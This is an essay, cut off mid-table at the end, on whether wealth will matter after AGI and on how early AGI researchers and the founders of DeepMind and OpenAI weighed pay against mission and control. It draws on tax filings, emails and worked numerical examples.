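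OpenAI also later told investors, in a notice on its website, that they could lose everything and should think of their investment as a donation, according to Heise's *Investments are donations*. NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* quotes the unusual reason, that investors may struggle to tell "what role money will play" once AGI exists. By then SoftBank was leading an investment round that valued the company at $300 billion.

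Those investors may have taken the warning seriously. By Miller's reasoning, they lost nothing by assuming that money would keep its value, since any other investment would be just as worthless if it didn't. The warning is weak evidence of what OpenAI's staff expected, because warning of total loss also protects a company from disappointed investors, and this warning made the product sound world-changing. In 2019, OpenAI said it wanted to attract employees with "startup-like equity", so it evidently thought many of them cared about shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, which no longer carries the warning, all shareholders have held the same ordinary stock since October 2025, and it rises in value with the company.

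### Why capital might matter more after AGI

L Rudolf L, who writes the blog No Set Gauge, thinks it is a mistake to expect money to stop mattering. In his essay on capital, AGI and human ambition, he notes that it is hard to buy talent today because the most gifted people are rare and hard to recognise, and many care more about their work than their pay. Once AI can do everyone's job, a rich person can run as many copies of the best worker as they can afford. Researchers who can't be hired for money alone are therefore helping to build technology that would let the rich get the same work done without them.

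Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (Astral Codex Ten, January 2025) summarises the rest of the argument. If AI also runs the businesses, nobody can overtake the rich by working hard or founding a company. Everyone has equally good AI investment advice, so all fortunes grow at the same rate and their ranking never changes. Governments become less generous because they no longer depend on an educated and productive population. L's best case is "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway", where even the poor live well but few people can change anything.

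Economists have modelled both reactions to such forecasts. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, builds on work by Chow and colleagues, who treat advanced AI as leading either to explosive growth or to catastrophe. People who expect to be much richer or dead have less reason to save, so they lend only at high interest rates. Maresca adds a contest for control of the machines. When AI replaces human workers, each household in his model receives a share of the AI labour in proportion to

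(own wealth / average wealth)^λ

If λ is 0, every household gets the same share of AI labour. If λ is 1, a household that is 10% richer than another gets 10% more, and if λ is 2, it gets 21% more. Households therefore save hard before AI arrives, but because they all do, none gets ahead and all have less to spend. With λ at 1, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% when λ is 0. They rise because a household that lends its money gives up capital that would have earned it a share of the AI labour. Interest rates would rise whether believers had stopped caring about savings or had started competing to save more, so a high rate alone would not show which had happened.

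Maresca assumes that wealth will buy control over AI, so his model can't show that it will. He also points out that the average household probably doesn't share the expert forecasts he uses. But the model does show that a selfish person who accepts both the forecasts and the assumption should want more money now.

Even if capital becomes more valuable, today's owners may not be the ones who benefit. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) notes that an index fund tracks existing companies, while most new growth may come from startups that ordinary investors can't buy. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* expects the value of capital to explode, but its title is a reminder that rich people can lose their property in a revolution. *On Owning Galaxies* says the idea that people will soon exchange OpenAI shares for moons and galaxies shows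 "a huge lack of imagination". A superintelligence that can rearrange galaxies may have no reason to honour shareholders' claims.

### The "permanent underclass"

In The New Yorker, Kyle Chayka writes that some people in Silicon Valley joke about escaping the "permanent underclass", the people who would never find work or get rich once AI takes the jobs. He thinks the joke reflects a sincere fear.

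Alexander has answered it twice. In his 2025 essay he gave eight reasons why inequality might not freeze, and the one he found "pretty likely" was that governments would step in. Voters who tolerate great fortunes while the economy needs entrepreneurs may be less willing to tolerate immortal plutocrats who do nothing. He also imagined an early singularity in which investments grow a thousandfold in a year and everyone receives a basic income of $50,000. Somebody who invested half of it would have $25 million a year later, so saving and investing early could matter as much as inherited wealth. Alexander considered how to get rich if L was right, but found nothing better than ordinary advice such as buying index funds.

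His second reply, Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (January 2026), is more dismissive. He sees only "a tiny shoreline of possibilities" between annihilation and unlimited plenty where a few oligarchs own everything. Even then, he jokes, Amodei's pledge to give away 10% of his wealth would leave everyone with at least a moon. He adds that the same few years would be the last chance to make a mark on history, and that anyone who can change the world can find someone to pay them for it. His example is St Veronica, whom Christians still honour for handing Jesus a cloth, although nobody remembers the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem that year.

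This is a good reason to do something more interesting than getting rich, but it isn't an especially selfless one, because Alexander is offering his readers lasting fame in exchange for a fortune.

Some of Alexander's readers were not reassured. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one asked what would happen if Amodei broke his pledge. Another noted that workers can now refuse a bad offer, whereas after AGI a government could halve the income of people whose opinions it disliked. But a commenter who sided with Alexander argued that if the present political order survives, citizens can vote themselves a basic income, and if it collapses, there is little reason to expect anyone to respect savers' property rights. This is a strong objection to hoarding, but it leaves out societies that protect property and share little of it, and there have been many of those in history.

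L himself didn't tell his readers to get rich. He wrote that he would be sad if his essay led anyone to take a job in quantitative finance, because it was a great time to do something ambitious.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A researcher has two offers. One pays $10 million more in total, and the other is closer to her mission of building AGI well. She would give up as much as $3 million for the mission job, counting everything she likes about it. She expects AGI before she has time to spend the extra money, and she considers three outcomes:

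- Abundance, in which nearly everything is free and the extra $10 million does only as much for her as $200,000 does today.
- Extinction, in which the money is worth nothing.
- A world in which capital keeps its value, so that $10 million is still worth $10 million.

To find what the extra pay is worth to her, she multiplies its value in each outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results.

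| What she expects | Abundance | Extinction | Capital keeps its value | Worth of the extra $10 million | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly abundance | 70% | 20% | 10% | $1.14 million | Mission |
| Mostly extinction | 10% | 80% | 10% | $1.02 million | Mission |
| Mixed | 50% | 20% | 30% | $3.10 million | Money, just |
| Capital probably lasts | 30% | 20% | 50% | $5.06 million | Money |

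With the chance of extinction fixed at 20%, taking the $10 million is the better choice for her once she thinks there is more than about a 29% chance that capital will keep its value. Her values are the same in every row, so the optimist and the pessimist who turn down the money are no more generous than the woman in the last row who takes it.

The result depends heavily on when she can spend the money. If she could enjoy $2 million of it before AGI, the offer would be worth about $2.9 million to the optimist and $2.8 million to the pessimist, almost enough to change their minds. If she wants the mission job only for the good future it might bring, a high chance of extinction lowers the value of both offers, and it favours the mission job only if her work can reduce the danger.

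But expecting fast growth can also make money more attractive. A commenter on *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* would rather save $1,000 today if it could become $1 million by 2040, when there will be better things to buy. If the researcher's capital grows tenfold in the world where it keeps its value, even the optimist, who gives that world only a 10% chance, has an offer worth about $10 million on average. She would still be right to hesitate if she only wants a comfortable life, because $100 million won't make her ten times as comfortable as $10 million. That reason doesn't apply to somebody who wants to own as much of the universe as possible.

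### When money buys influence over the outcome

Instead of keeping money for herself, the researcher could spend it before AGI arrives, on computers for a project she believes in or on research to make AI safer. Then it wouldn't matter whether dollars keep their value afterwards.

Suppose another $10 billion of safety research would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and each dollar helps equally. Her $10 million would then lower it by one in 100,000, which saves 80,000 of 8 billion lives on average. If her own work in the mission job would lower it by one in a million, that saves 8,000 lives, so an altruist should take the higher pay and give it all away. If her work would instead lower the risk by one in 10,000, it saves 800,000 lives, and she should take the mission job. And if the better-paid job itself adds one in 100,000 to the risk, her donation only cancels that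 increase.

This defence of high pay is weaker for someone who wants to buy computers for a frontier lab that has already raised billions. But $10 million would pay 20 researchers at a small institute $500,000 each for a year. A founder who controls billions, or a donor to small projects, can more plausibly claim to need a fortune for the mission than an employee at a well-funded lab can.

People who want influence also have a reason to spend early. Few people now spend money to steer AI development, but after AGI, anyone trying to use money for influence would have to compete with everyone who had saved. Waiting makes sense for someone who expects most other savers to spend their fortunes on themselves and is confident that nobody will confiscate hers. Otherwise, a researcher who claims to be saving to improve the world after AGI should explain why the money wouldn't do more good now.

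### What turning down money can prove

To the optimist in the example, refusing $10 million costs $1.14 million, and in return she gets a job she values at $3 million. The same refusal would look like a large sacrifice to someone who expects an ordinary retirement. Her indifference to money is prudent, and it tells us little about whether she cares about anyone else. A colleague who holds out for every share may be greedy, but may also agree with her about when AGI will arrive and simply expect property to survive it. A third researcher may take the money to give it away. To judge their motives, we need to know what each expected the money to be worth.

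Researchers partly reveal whether they expect money to matter after AGI by the pay terms they ask for. Someone who is sure that money will be worthless by then should prefer cash now to shares she can't sell for years, and should gladly borrow money she needn't repay until 2040. If she bargains hard for equity, she may not believe her forecast. But she may also be hedging, since even a 10% chance that capital keeps its value is worth preparing for if her shares could then grow a thousandfold.

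## How did AGI researchers of the 2000s make a living?

Almost nobody paid for AGI research in the 2000s, so few of the people doing it had to choose between building AGI and getting rich. They lived on small donations, contract programming, research posts or money from an earlier business.

Even ordinary AI had a poor reputation, and anyone who openly wanted to build a mind as general as a person's risked looking even stranger. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) notes that people often call the early 2000s an "AI winter", a period when funding and interest dry up. *Man and Machine* (2013) quotes a 2005 New York Times report that computer scientists avoided the term "artificial intelligence" "for fear of being viewed as wild-eyed dreamers". It adds that many researchers still used other names, such as "informatics", partly because these helped them win funding.

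### The Plan to Singularity

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) tried to work out what a superhuman AI would cost and who might pay for it. He was 20 when he posted version 1.0 to his mailing lists on January 1, 2000, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He wanted to build a "seed AI", a program that starts less intelligent than people and keeps redesigning itself until it is more intelligent. His target was 2010, or preferably 2005. He chose these dates because he feared that the nanotechnology war he expected would wipe out humanity if the AI came much later, not because he thought they were the most likely.

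He divided the fundraising into stages and admitted that even the orders of magnitude were guesses. Between $1,000 and $12,000 would cover the legal work of setting up a charity. With $100,000 to $1 million, the charity could employ at least two programmers, including himself. About $10 million would pay for full development teams and professional writers, and $100 million to $1 billion, or more, should be enough to reach the singularity. By 2024, Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion without reaching it.

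Yudkowsky hoped to make the project the favourite charity of Silicon Valley's new millionaires, with foundations as a second source of money. He ruled out venture capital because he thought a start-up would spend years becoming profitable before its founders could begin the real work, by which time "the planet will probably have fried". Investors would also want to keep the code private, whereas he thought one employee and a thousand volunteers would achieve more than ten employees. He also doubted that an investor would back people who wanted to end the human condition and saw profit as a pleasant side effect.

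He did not expect everyone involved to stay poor. The core software would be free, but companies built around it could sell support, training and tools that made programming cheaper. Singularitarians, he wrote, would probably serve the cause better "if we were filthy rich". He mentioned Eric Raymond, an advocate of free software, whose 0.3% of a newly listed company had turned out to be worth $36 million. Although he thought he might well get both wealth and the singularity, he put the singularity first, and warned his readers not to make a company their main aim because "no IPO profit can compare to immortality and transhumanity".

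Yudkowsky also saw no virtue in suffering for the cause. He thought that building an AI was as real a job as running a factory, so full-time staff should be paid if the money was there. He also thought that asking people for sacrifices would use up willpower the project might need in a crisis, and he was unimpressed by the idea that working 16-hour days makes someone worthy to save the world. The low pay of the following years was therefore due to a lack of money.

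He worried that rich donors might end up in charge. In his "nightmare scenario", the seed AI is almost ready to run when a board of donors, who had only thought the singularity sounded cool, loses its nerve or starts meddling with the design. He wanted contracts that would let the engineers leave together and take the code with them.

Yudkowsky later added a note saying that the creation of the Singularity Institute in July 2000 had made much of the plan obsolete. He now thought a small private team might be able to build a seed AI with fewer resources and without creating an industry first. The institute did not plan to publish its code. He kept the old plan as a fallback but has since disowned it, telling visitors to his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier "as having been written by a different person".

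### Living on $24,000 a year

Yudkowsky founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who also supported it with their own money. Its official purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In April, *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* (Yudkowsky, 2001) announced that American donors could deduct their gifts from their taxes. That summer the institute started work on Flare, a programming language meant for AI, but cancelled the project in 2003.

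In November 2002, the Singularity Institute's main backers, the Atkinses, told the Extropians' mailing list that they had money troubles and could no longer fund the institute. Yudkowsky (2002) wrote in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* that his fellowship had paid $24,000 a year and that he had lived rent-free in a property the couple owned. He thought he would need about $32,000 to replace both. He could survive on $24,000, but probably without going to conferences.

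Another donor had given enough for four more months. If nobody else donated, Yudkowsky planned to live on his savings until they ran dangerously low, and then find a job that left him enough energy to do some of the work. He said he would count that as a failure, because nobody could realistically do this work part-time. He expected little from big foundations because he thought their committee members were "afraid of looking foolish to each other".

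In a reply to Yudkowsky, the programmer Hal Finney advised him to get a degree because funders often care more about credentials than ideas. Finney added that he had never found Yudkowsky's goal of reaching the singularity in 2008 credible. As a self-taught programmer, Yudkowsky could probably have earned a good deal more than $24,000, even after the dot-com crash, but he had fewer well-paid alternatives than someone with a doctorate.

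Yudkowsky stayed at the institute, which is better evidence of devotion than a message asking for money. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's review of the institute's tax filings, finds that it paid him research grants until 2005 and a salary from 2006. In May 2004 the institute was looking for donors to match $10,000 in gifts, all of it for what Tyler Emerson, the new executive director, called a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky in *The SIAI Voice* (Emerson, 2004). Emerson also listed the donations for March and April, which came to about $9,000. One supporter had given $7,000 of that, and some people were sending $10 a month. The institute, whose development team had two confirmed members, announced in the same bulletin that it aimed "to produce the world's first artificial general intelligence".

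### From building AI to warning about it

The institute's aims were already changing. LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* dates Yudkowsky's change of mind about AI to between 2000 and 2003. By 2004 the institute's policy was not to start any project that might threaten humanity until someone had proved the result would be good for everyone. It moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005, and in 2007 it dropped building an AI as its official purpose.

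This caution may have cost it money. In early 2011 Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the staff. In his notes (Karnofsky 2011), he suggests that people with real insight into AGI should be able to sell harmless products along the way, such as speech recognition or translation software, both to make a profit and to show that they knew what they were doing. The staff disagreed, because knowledge useful for building AGI could help somebody else build an unsafe one first.

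Nobody knew whether they could have made such products, and Karnofsky had seen few achievements that he would call "impressive". They appeared to be giving up income for the mission, but they may not have been able to earn that income, which would have made it easy to refuse.

Pay had improved by then. Yudkowsky was earning about $80,000 a year, the president, Michael Vassar, $60,000, and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. Three others received room, board and $1,500 a month. Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* offered fellows room, board and, if they needed it, airfare, "but no other stipend". The institute spent about $500,000 a year, which put it in the second of the four stages that Yudkowsky had sketched in 1999. A theft in 2009 cost it $118,803, nearly a fifth of that year's income.

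The reviewer of the tax filings thought Yudkowsky could have earned "a fair amount more" as a software developer in private industry. Yudkowsky said in 2011 that he spent roughly what he earned and was not saving for retirement. One would expect this from someone who thinks the singularity will come before he retires, though he also pointed out that the Bay Area is expensive. Some critics asked why a man who believed that donations might decide the fate of the world didn't take a smaller salary. He had argued in his 1999 plan that a project that relies on constant sacrifice has nothing in reserve when things go wrong.

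The institute became MIRI in 2013, and Yudkowsky has campaigned since 2023 for a halt to the development of advanced AI. According to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, MIRI spent $6.51 million in 2024 and had assets of $16.5 million. It had come close to the third stage of Yudkowsky's plan, but was now trying to prevent the development of the AI he had planned to build.

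### Goertzel, Voss and Legg

Ben Goertzel had already tried the route that Yudkowsky ruled out. In the late 1990s, he left academia and founded a company in New York, later called Webmind, to build a thinking machine. It planned to support itself by selling software that sorted documents and predicted markets. Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about investors, who funded the company during the dot-com boom, but he was right that they would not wait long. Webmind collapsed in 2001.

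Goertzel started again the same year with a much smaller company, Novamente. It funded its AGI research with contract work, including developing language software and analyzing biological data. Several of its programmers were in Brazil, where salaries were lower. At a conference in 2009, Goertzel gave a talk on "Virtual Pets, Robot Children, Artificial Bioscientists, and Beyond". He presented these as steps towards AGI, though they also sound like possible lines of business.

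Novamente is fairly good evidence that Goertzel wanted AGI more than money, because a contractor who only wanted money would have kept the profits. Webmind is harder to interpret. Success would have made its founder rich as well as famous for building the first thinking machine, so the attempt doesn't show which he wanted more.

Peter Voss could afford to work without a salary. He had built up a business-software company and taken it public, then spent several years studying intelligence before founding Adaptive A.I. in 2001. Later in the 2000s, he started another company to sell automated telephone agents based on his research. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), which he co-wrote, credits him, Goertzel and Shane Legg with coining the term "AGI".

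Voss passes the third test in the first section because he kept working once he was rich. But forgoing a salary costs a rich man little, and he owned the companies, so he stood to gain if his research succeeded. He mainly gave up time that he could have spent running another ordinary software business or relaxing on the beach.

Legg, a New Zealander, worked for Goertzel at Webmind and then moved to Switzerland for a doctorate with Marcus Hutter. He finished in 2008, and his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, won a $10,000 prize from a Canadian singularity group. He then held junior research posts, first in finance in Switzerland and then in neuroscience in London. For most of the decade, he lived on the pay of a student or a young academic, although banks and hedge funds were hiring people good at mathematics and programming.

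Doctoral students in every subject accept low pay, often because they expect the degree to lead to a better job. Legg had less reason than most to expect this, because few universities or companies wanted an expert on superintelligence. His choice of topic is therefore better evidence of what he cared about than his income is.

### Mailing lists, conferences and Thiel's money

These people found one another mostly by email. The Extropians had a mailing list in the 1990s, and Yudkowsky launched one for singularitarians in March 1999. SL4 followed in February 2000, its name short for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how much future technology a person could contemplate calmly. He said that people get enthusiastic about ideas one level above what they are used to, but warned that a gap of four levels "can get you burned at the stake".

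In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky guessed that an article needed at least 1,000 readers to produce one person who would help. A mailing list gathered such people, who could use it to argue about theory, look for jobs and ask for money. The projects also overlapped. Yudkowsky's *Singularity Institute releases 'Levels of Organization'* announced a draft chapter for Goertzel and Pennachin's book, and Legg commented on Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008).

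Conferences gave AGI researchers somewhere to meet and publish. Goertzel helped organise a workshop on AGI near Washington in 2006 and the first full conference at the University of Memphis in 2008. By 2011 the stigma around AGI was fading, and Google, a very rich employer, had begun to take an interest. That year's conference was at Google's headquarters in California. The Singularity Institute's staff, who were preparing papers and demonstrations for it, told Karnofsky that Google had hired a friend of theirs for its own AGI team.

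The Singularity Summits drew a larger audience. The institute held the first at Stanford University in 2006 with Ray Kurzweil and the investor and PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, and ran one every year until 2012. Admission was free until 2008. The 2007 Summit cost $101,577, a large sum for a small charity, but by 2010 ticket sales and sponsors more than covered the costs. The speakers included well-known scientists and philosophers as well as believers, which made the subject more respectable. Legg and Demis Hassabis both spoke in 2010, the year they co-founded DeepMind.

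Thiel's money made much of this possible. He matched up to $100,000 of other people's donations in the winter of 2005–06 and gave $125,000 in 2007, when two other donors together gave $198,000. In the year before Karnofsky's interview, he gave $250,000, between a third and a half of the institute's income. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Transparency and Financials* lists his foundation among the donors who have given at least $500,000.

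Another on that list is Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype. The staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas, found none, and became a donor. In 1999 Yudkowsky had correctly predicted where the money would come from, but he had greatly overestimated how much there would be.

The researchers' modest incomes thus depended on people who had become very rich from ordinary technology companies. Someone who wanted AGI and had a talent for business could reasonably have concluded that it was better to become a wealthy funder like Thiel than a researcher who relied on his support.

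### Who enters a field that pays badly?

The November 2008 blog post *Why Do You Want to Build a Superintelligent Artifact?* says that nearly every AI researcher the blogger had talked to dreamed of building an intelligence at or above the human level. The blogger listed money as one possible motive, but noted that the rewards were highly speculative and that "most bright people could earn a lot more money" from more conservative work.

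Low pay has a selection effect because it keeps out people who come for the money. A programmer who could earn $70,000 a year elsewhere will take an AGI job that pays $24,000 only if everything else about the job is worth more than $46,000 a year to her.

In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 people with the right skills, 100 value AGI work, apart from its pay, at $50,000 a year, and the rest value it at $5,000. If AGI jobs pay more than $5,000 but less than $50,000 a year below other jobs, only the devoted 100 will take them. If AGI jobs later pay as well as any other, all 10,000 will be willing to take one, and the devoted will be 1% of the candidates, even if they haven't changed. Stories about the AGI researchers of 2002 may therefore be true and still reveal very little about a typical employee of a frontier lab today.

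The calculation also gives only a minimum for how much a researcher valued the work. A woman who values it at $50,000 a year will accept a $24,000 fellowship but leave for an offer that pays $100,000 more than the lab. Her colleague might refuse $10 million, but in 2002 their choices would have looked the same.

People could also value the job for the freedom to work without a boss or the admiration of a few hundred people on a mailing list. Stigma makes a job less attractive, but it bothers some people less than others, and some even enjoy feeling that only they can see what is coming. A professor who announced that he was building a superintelligence could lose his colleagues' respect and his grants. Yudkowsky and Voss worked outside the universities and had less academic reputation to lose.

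Some of them may also have hoped to get rich. A one-in-a-hundred chance of making $10 million is worth $100,000 on average, or about four years of Yudkowsky's fellowship. This could explain why a selfish person would join a start-up such as Webmind, but not why they would work for a charity with no shares to offer. The record is also biased towards people who stayed, because someone who spent a year on AGI, ran out of savings and took a job at a bank is unlikely to appear in a history of the field.

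Yudkowsky's early years at the institute are the hardest to explain by money. He had no equity, earned little and was ready to use up his savings to continue. At least a few people, then, put AGI ahead of a comfortable income when the difference was some tens of thousands of dollars a year. Goertzel's years of contract work and Legg's choice of doctorate are weaker evidence of this. None of the three had yet been offered millions to do something else, and Legg would soon own part of a company that Google wanted to buy.

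## How did the founders of the main AGI companies choose between money and control?

Founders of AGI companies have had far bigger offers than the researchers of the 2000s, and several took less money for more say over the technology. Demis Hassabis turned down a higher bid for DeepMind, Sam Altman ran OpenAI without owning shares in it, and Anthropic's founders designed a vote that they can keep after giving away nearly all their stock. These choices are hard to explain by greed alone, but they don't show what the founders wanted the control for. The founders also had less freedom to choose over time, because compute, the processing power that trains AI, soon cost more than any donor would give.

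### DeepMind sells itself to Google

Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to the 2010 Singularity Summit. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 magazine profile, describes his talk there as a pretext for getting a minute with Peter Thiel, who funded the conference. It worked, and Thiel invested £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind raised. Hassabis had been preparing for years. He had run a video-game studio, which a friend from his student days thinks he founded simply to learn how to manage people, and had then done a doctorate in neuroscience to learn how the brain stores knowledge.

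Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $600 million. Early investors earned a 5,000% return, which would have turned Thiel's stake into roughly £70 million. Hassabis did not need to sell, since DeepMind had plenty of cash and he had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, says Hassabis was unenthusiastic about joining Google but disliked the time and effort that fundraising took. Facebook offered more money, but Hassabis turned it down after talking to Mark Zuckerberg.

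He asked Google for terms unrelated to price. Nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and Google agreed to create an ethics board, which Efrati (2014) called an unusual step in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that both companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The agreement gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology once it existed, and another source said that all three founders sat on the board. The founders were trying to keep control of the product they cared about most after selling the company.

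Refusing Facebook was not a great personal sacrifice for Hassabis, because his stock in the Google deal was probably worth around £100 million. But the refusal shows that he thought who owned the company mattered more than the extra money. Hodson concludes that Hassabis cares about money only as far as it helps his life's work.

The terms were weaker than they looked. The Guardian repeatedly asked who was on the ethics board, and the only answer it got on the record was Hassabis's statement in 2016 that it was "an internal board". DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, when it spent £200 million on staff, and Google covered the losses. The founders spent years negotiating for more independence, arguing that no single company should control such powerful AI. They suggested a partial spin-out or a legal structure of the kind that non-profits use. Google's parent, Alphabet, ended the talks in April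 2021, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), and a board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work.

The military condition has lapsed too. Google has agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons, which Mowshowitz (2026) calls "a cautionary tale" in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chair, and his successor reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Engineers told Nolan (2026), in *Google’s DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, that they feared DeepMind was losing its separation from Google. Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its research autonomy.

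Hassabis got twelve years in which he rarely had to think about revenue. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) credits Google's cash with giving his scientists the freedom to do speculative research. The 2014 deal with Google was a good one for someone who mainly wanted to do the science, but a poor one for someone who mainly wanted power. The LessWrong reviewer interprets it as Hassabis choosing to be a scientist rather than Ender, the boy commander in a science-fiction novel on whom humanity's survival depends.

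### What OpenAI paid its first researchers

Altman proposed the project that became OpenAI in an email to Elon Musk in May 2015. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of messages that OpenAI released and exhibits from Musk's later lawsuit. Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought "someone other than Google" should do it first. He wanted the technology to belong to the world through a non-profit and the staff to get "startup-like compensation if it works".

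A month later he refined the pay plan. Researchers would receive shares in Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran, so that their gains would be "uncorrelated to what they build". A researcher whose fortune depends on hundreds of unrelated start-ups has no financial reason to rush the release of a dangerous AI. Musk thought the arrangement muddied people's incentives and suggested an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it, but he accepted the non-profit.

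Musk's draft of OpenAI's December 2015 launch announcement warned recruits that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer". He told Altman that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone. He proposed raising everybody's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, and reported that the team was saying "bring on the deepmind offers". The next day, OpenAI raised each founding salary from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked for a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers.

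In February 2016 Greg Brockman, who ran recruitment, sent Musk a list of what rivals were paying.

| Researcher | Rival pay or offer, per year | OpenAI's terms at the time |
|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | $250,000 from DeepMind, perhaps $300,000 after bargaining | $275,000 plus Y Combinator shares |
| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million from Facebook, but only a spoken offer | $275,000 plus Y Combinator shares |
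| Ian Goodfellow | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares at Google | $275,000 plus Y Combinator shares |
| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 at Facebook, much of it in shares | $175,000 plus a bonus of about $125,000 |

By these figures, Zaremba gave up nearly $1 million a year before counting the Y Combinator shares, and Schulman gave up little or nothing after the raise. Goodfellow told Brockman that money was not his main concern but that he wanted to be able to buy a house in the Bay Area. Tulloch was "very close to saying yes" but worried about the pay cut and stayed at Facebook.

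Brockman asked whether to hold firm on the offers, and Musk replied, "Let's go higher." OpenAI's 2016 tax return shows that it paid Goodfellow more than $800,000, although he only started in March, and Ilya Sutskever, its research director, about $1.9 million. There is therefore no evidence that Goodfellow took a pay cut, and he was back at Google about a year later. Sutskever may still have made a sacrifice, because Brockman told a colleague in 2017 that Sutskever had in effect contributed millions by leaving his earning potential at Google "on the table".

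The mission also saved OpenAI money. Sutskever told Musk in January 2016 that it would be fine to stop sharing the science later, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Brockman later called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". They may have been sincere, but they also had a practical reason to talk about the mission.

### The fight over who would control OpenAI

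In 2017 OpenAI's founders worked out what AGI might cost. Sutskever told Musk that July that the size of the computer limits what researchers can discover, because they make breakthroughs with experiments that run for a week or so, and that "no amount of cleverness" makes up for a slow computer. Google had far more chips. OpenAI says it concluded that it needed billions of dollars a year, much more than anyone thought it could raise as a non-profit.

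Everyone then agreed to consider a for-profit company, but they fell out over who would own it. Musk wanted 50% to 60% of the shares and, at the start, unequivocal control. He expected his influence to fall to about a quarter of the votes as the board grew to 16 people. Brockman and Sutskever were flexible about almost everything else, but they insisted on an ironclad agreement that no single person would ever have absolute control of AGI.

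On September 20, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", signed by himself and Brockman. The two wrote that they wanted to work with Musk so much that they were "happy to give up on the equity, personal control, make ourselves easily firable". But they objected that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want that control, but he had also said he needed to be the company's chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he hated being a chief executive. Sutskever and Brockman shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, and they saw no sense in responding with a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself.

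They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was "truly" his "primary motivation". They admitted that they had let the prospect of financial returns in two or three years influence their decisions, and that they had not pushed on control because they thought "our equity is good enough, so why worry?"

This is unusually good evidence about motives, because the two men were writing privately to the people they most needed to keep, and they admitted something embarrassing. It shows that money had influenced them, and also that they were ashamed of it and prepared to risk the whole deal once they noticed.

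Musk replied within ten minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who paid for other people's start-up. The following winter he argued that OpenAI could match Google only by joining his car company, Tesla. He left the board in February 2018. That December he put OpenAI's chance of mattering at 0% without a dramatic change and wrote, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

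The founders had tried other ways of raising the money, including asking for donations. They also considered raising $10 billion by selling a digital currency to the public, but dropped the idea after members of the safety team objected. According to Brockman's notes, Musk had warned them about donors, saying that Bill Gates had not even stopped by the office and that people who saw a figure of $10 billion were "going to run to the hills".

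### A cap of one hundred times

In March 2019, OpenAI created a capped-profit company controlled by its non-profit. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a fixed limit, which for the first investors was 100 times what they put in. Anything above the limit belonged to the non-profit.

An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If her share of the profits came to $400 million, she would keep all of it. If it came to $3 billion, she would keep $1 billion and the other $2 billion would go to the non-profit.

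This cap would hardly have affected an investor who only hoped to get very rich, but it mattered to anyone who thought, as the founders said they did, that AGI might capture a large part of the world economy. The founders also let the board cancel all the equity if safety required it, as Altman reminded Musk in 2022.

Altman told him in the same message, "I personally have no equity and never have." Altman was already rich from investing in start-ups, so he gave up less comfort than most people would have by going without equity. OpenAI allowed only a minority of its directors to hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. Because Altman had no shares, he could vote on these decisions, from which Brockman was excluded as a shareholder. Altman's choice is good evidence that he did not put wealth first, but a wish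 for control explains it at least as well as devotion to AGI does.

The cap lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. It exchanged its claim on everything above the caps for ordinary shares, about 26% of the company, and the right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) values the stake at about $130 billion.

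Whether this was a good trade for the charity depends on how much AGI is worth. Suppose, for simplicity, that the caps of all investors and employees added up to $1 trillion and that nobody had a right to extra shares.

| Total that OpenAI eventually pays out | Non-profit's share under the caps | Non-profit's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
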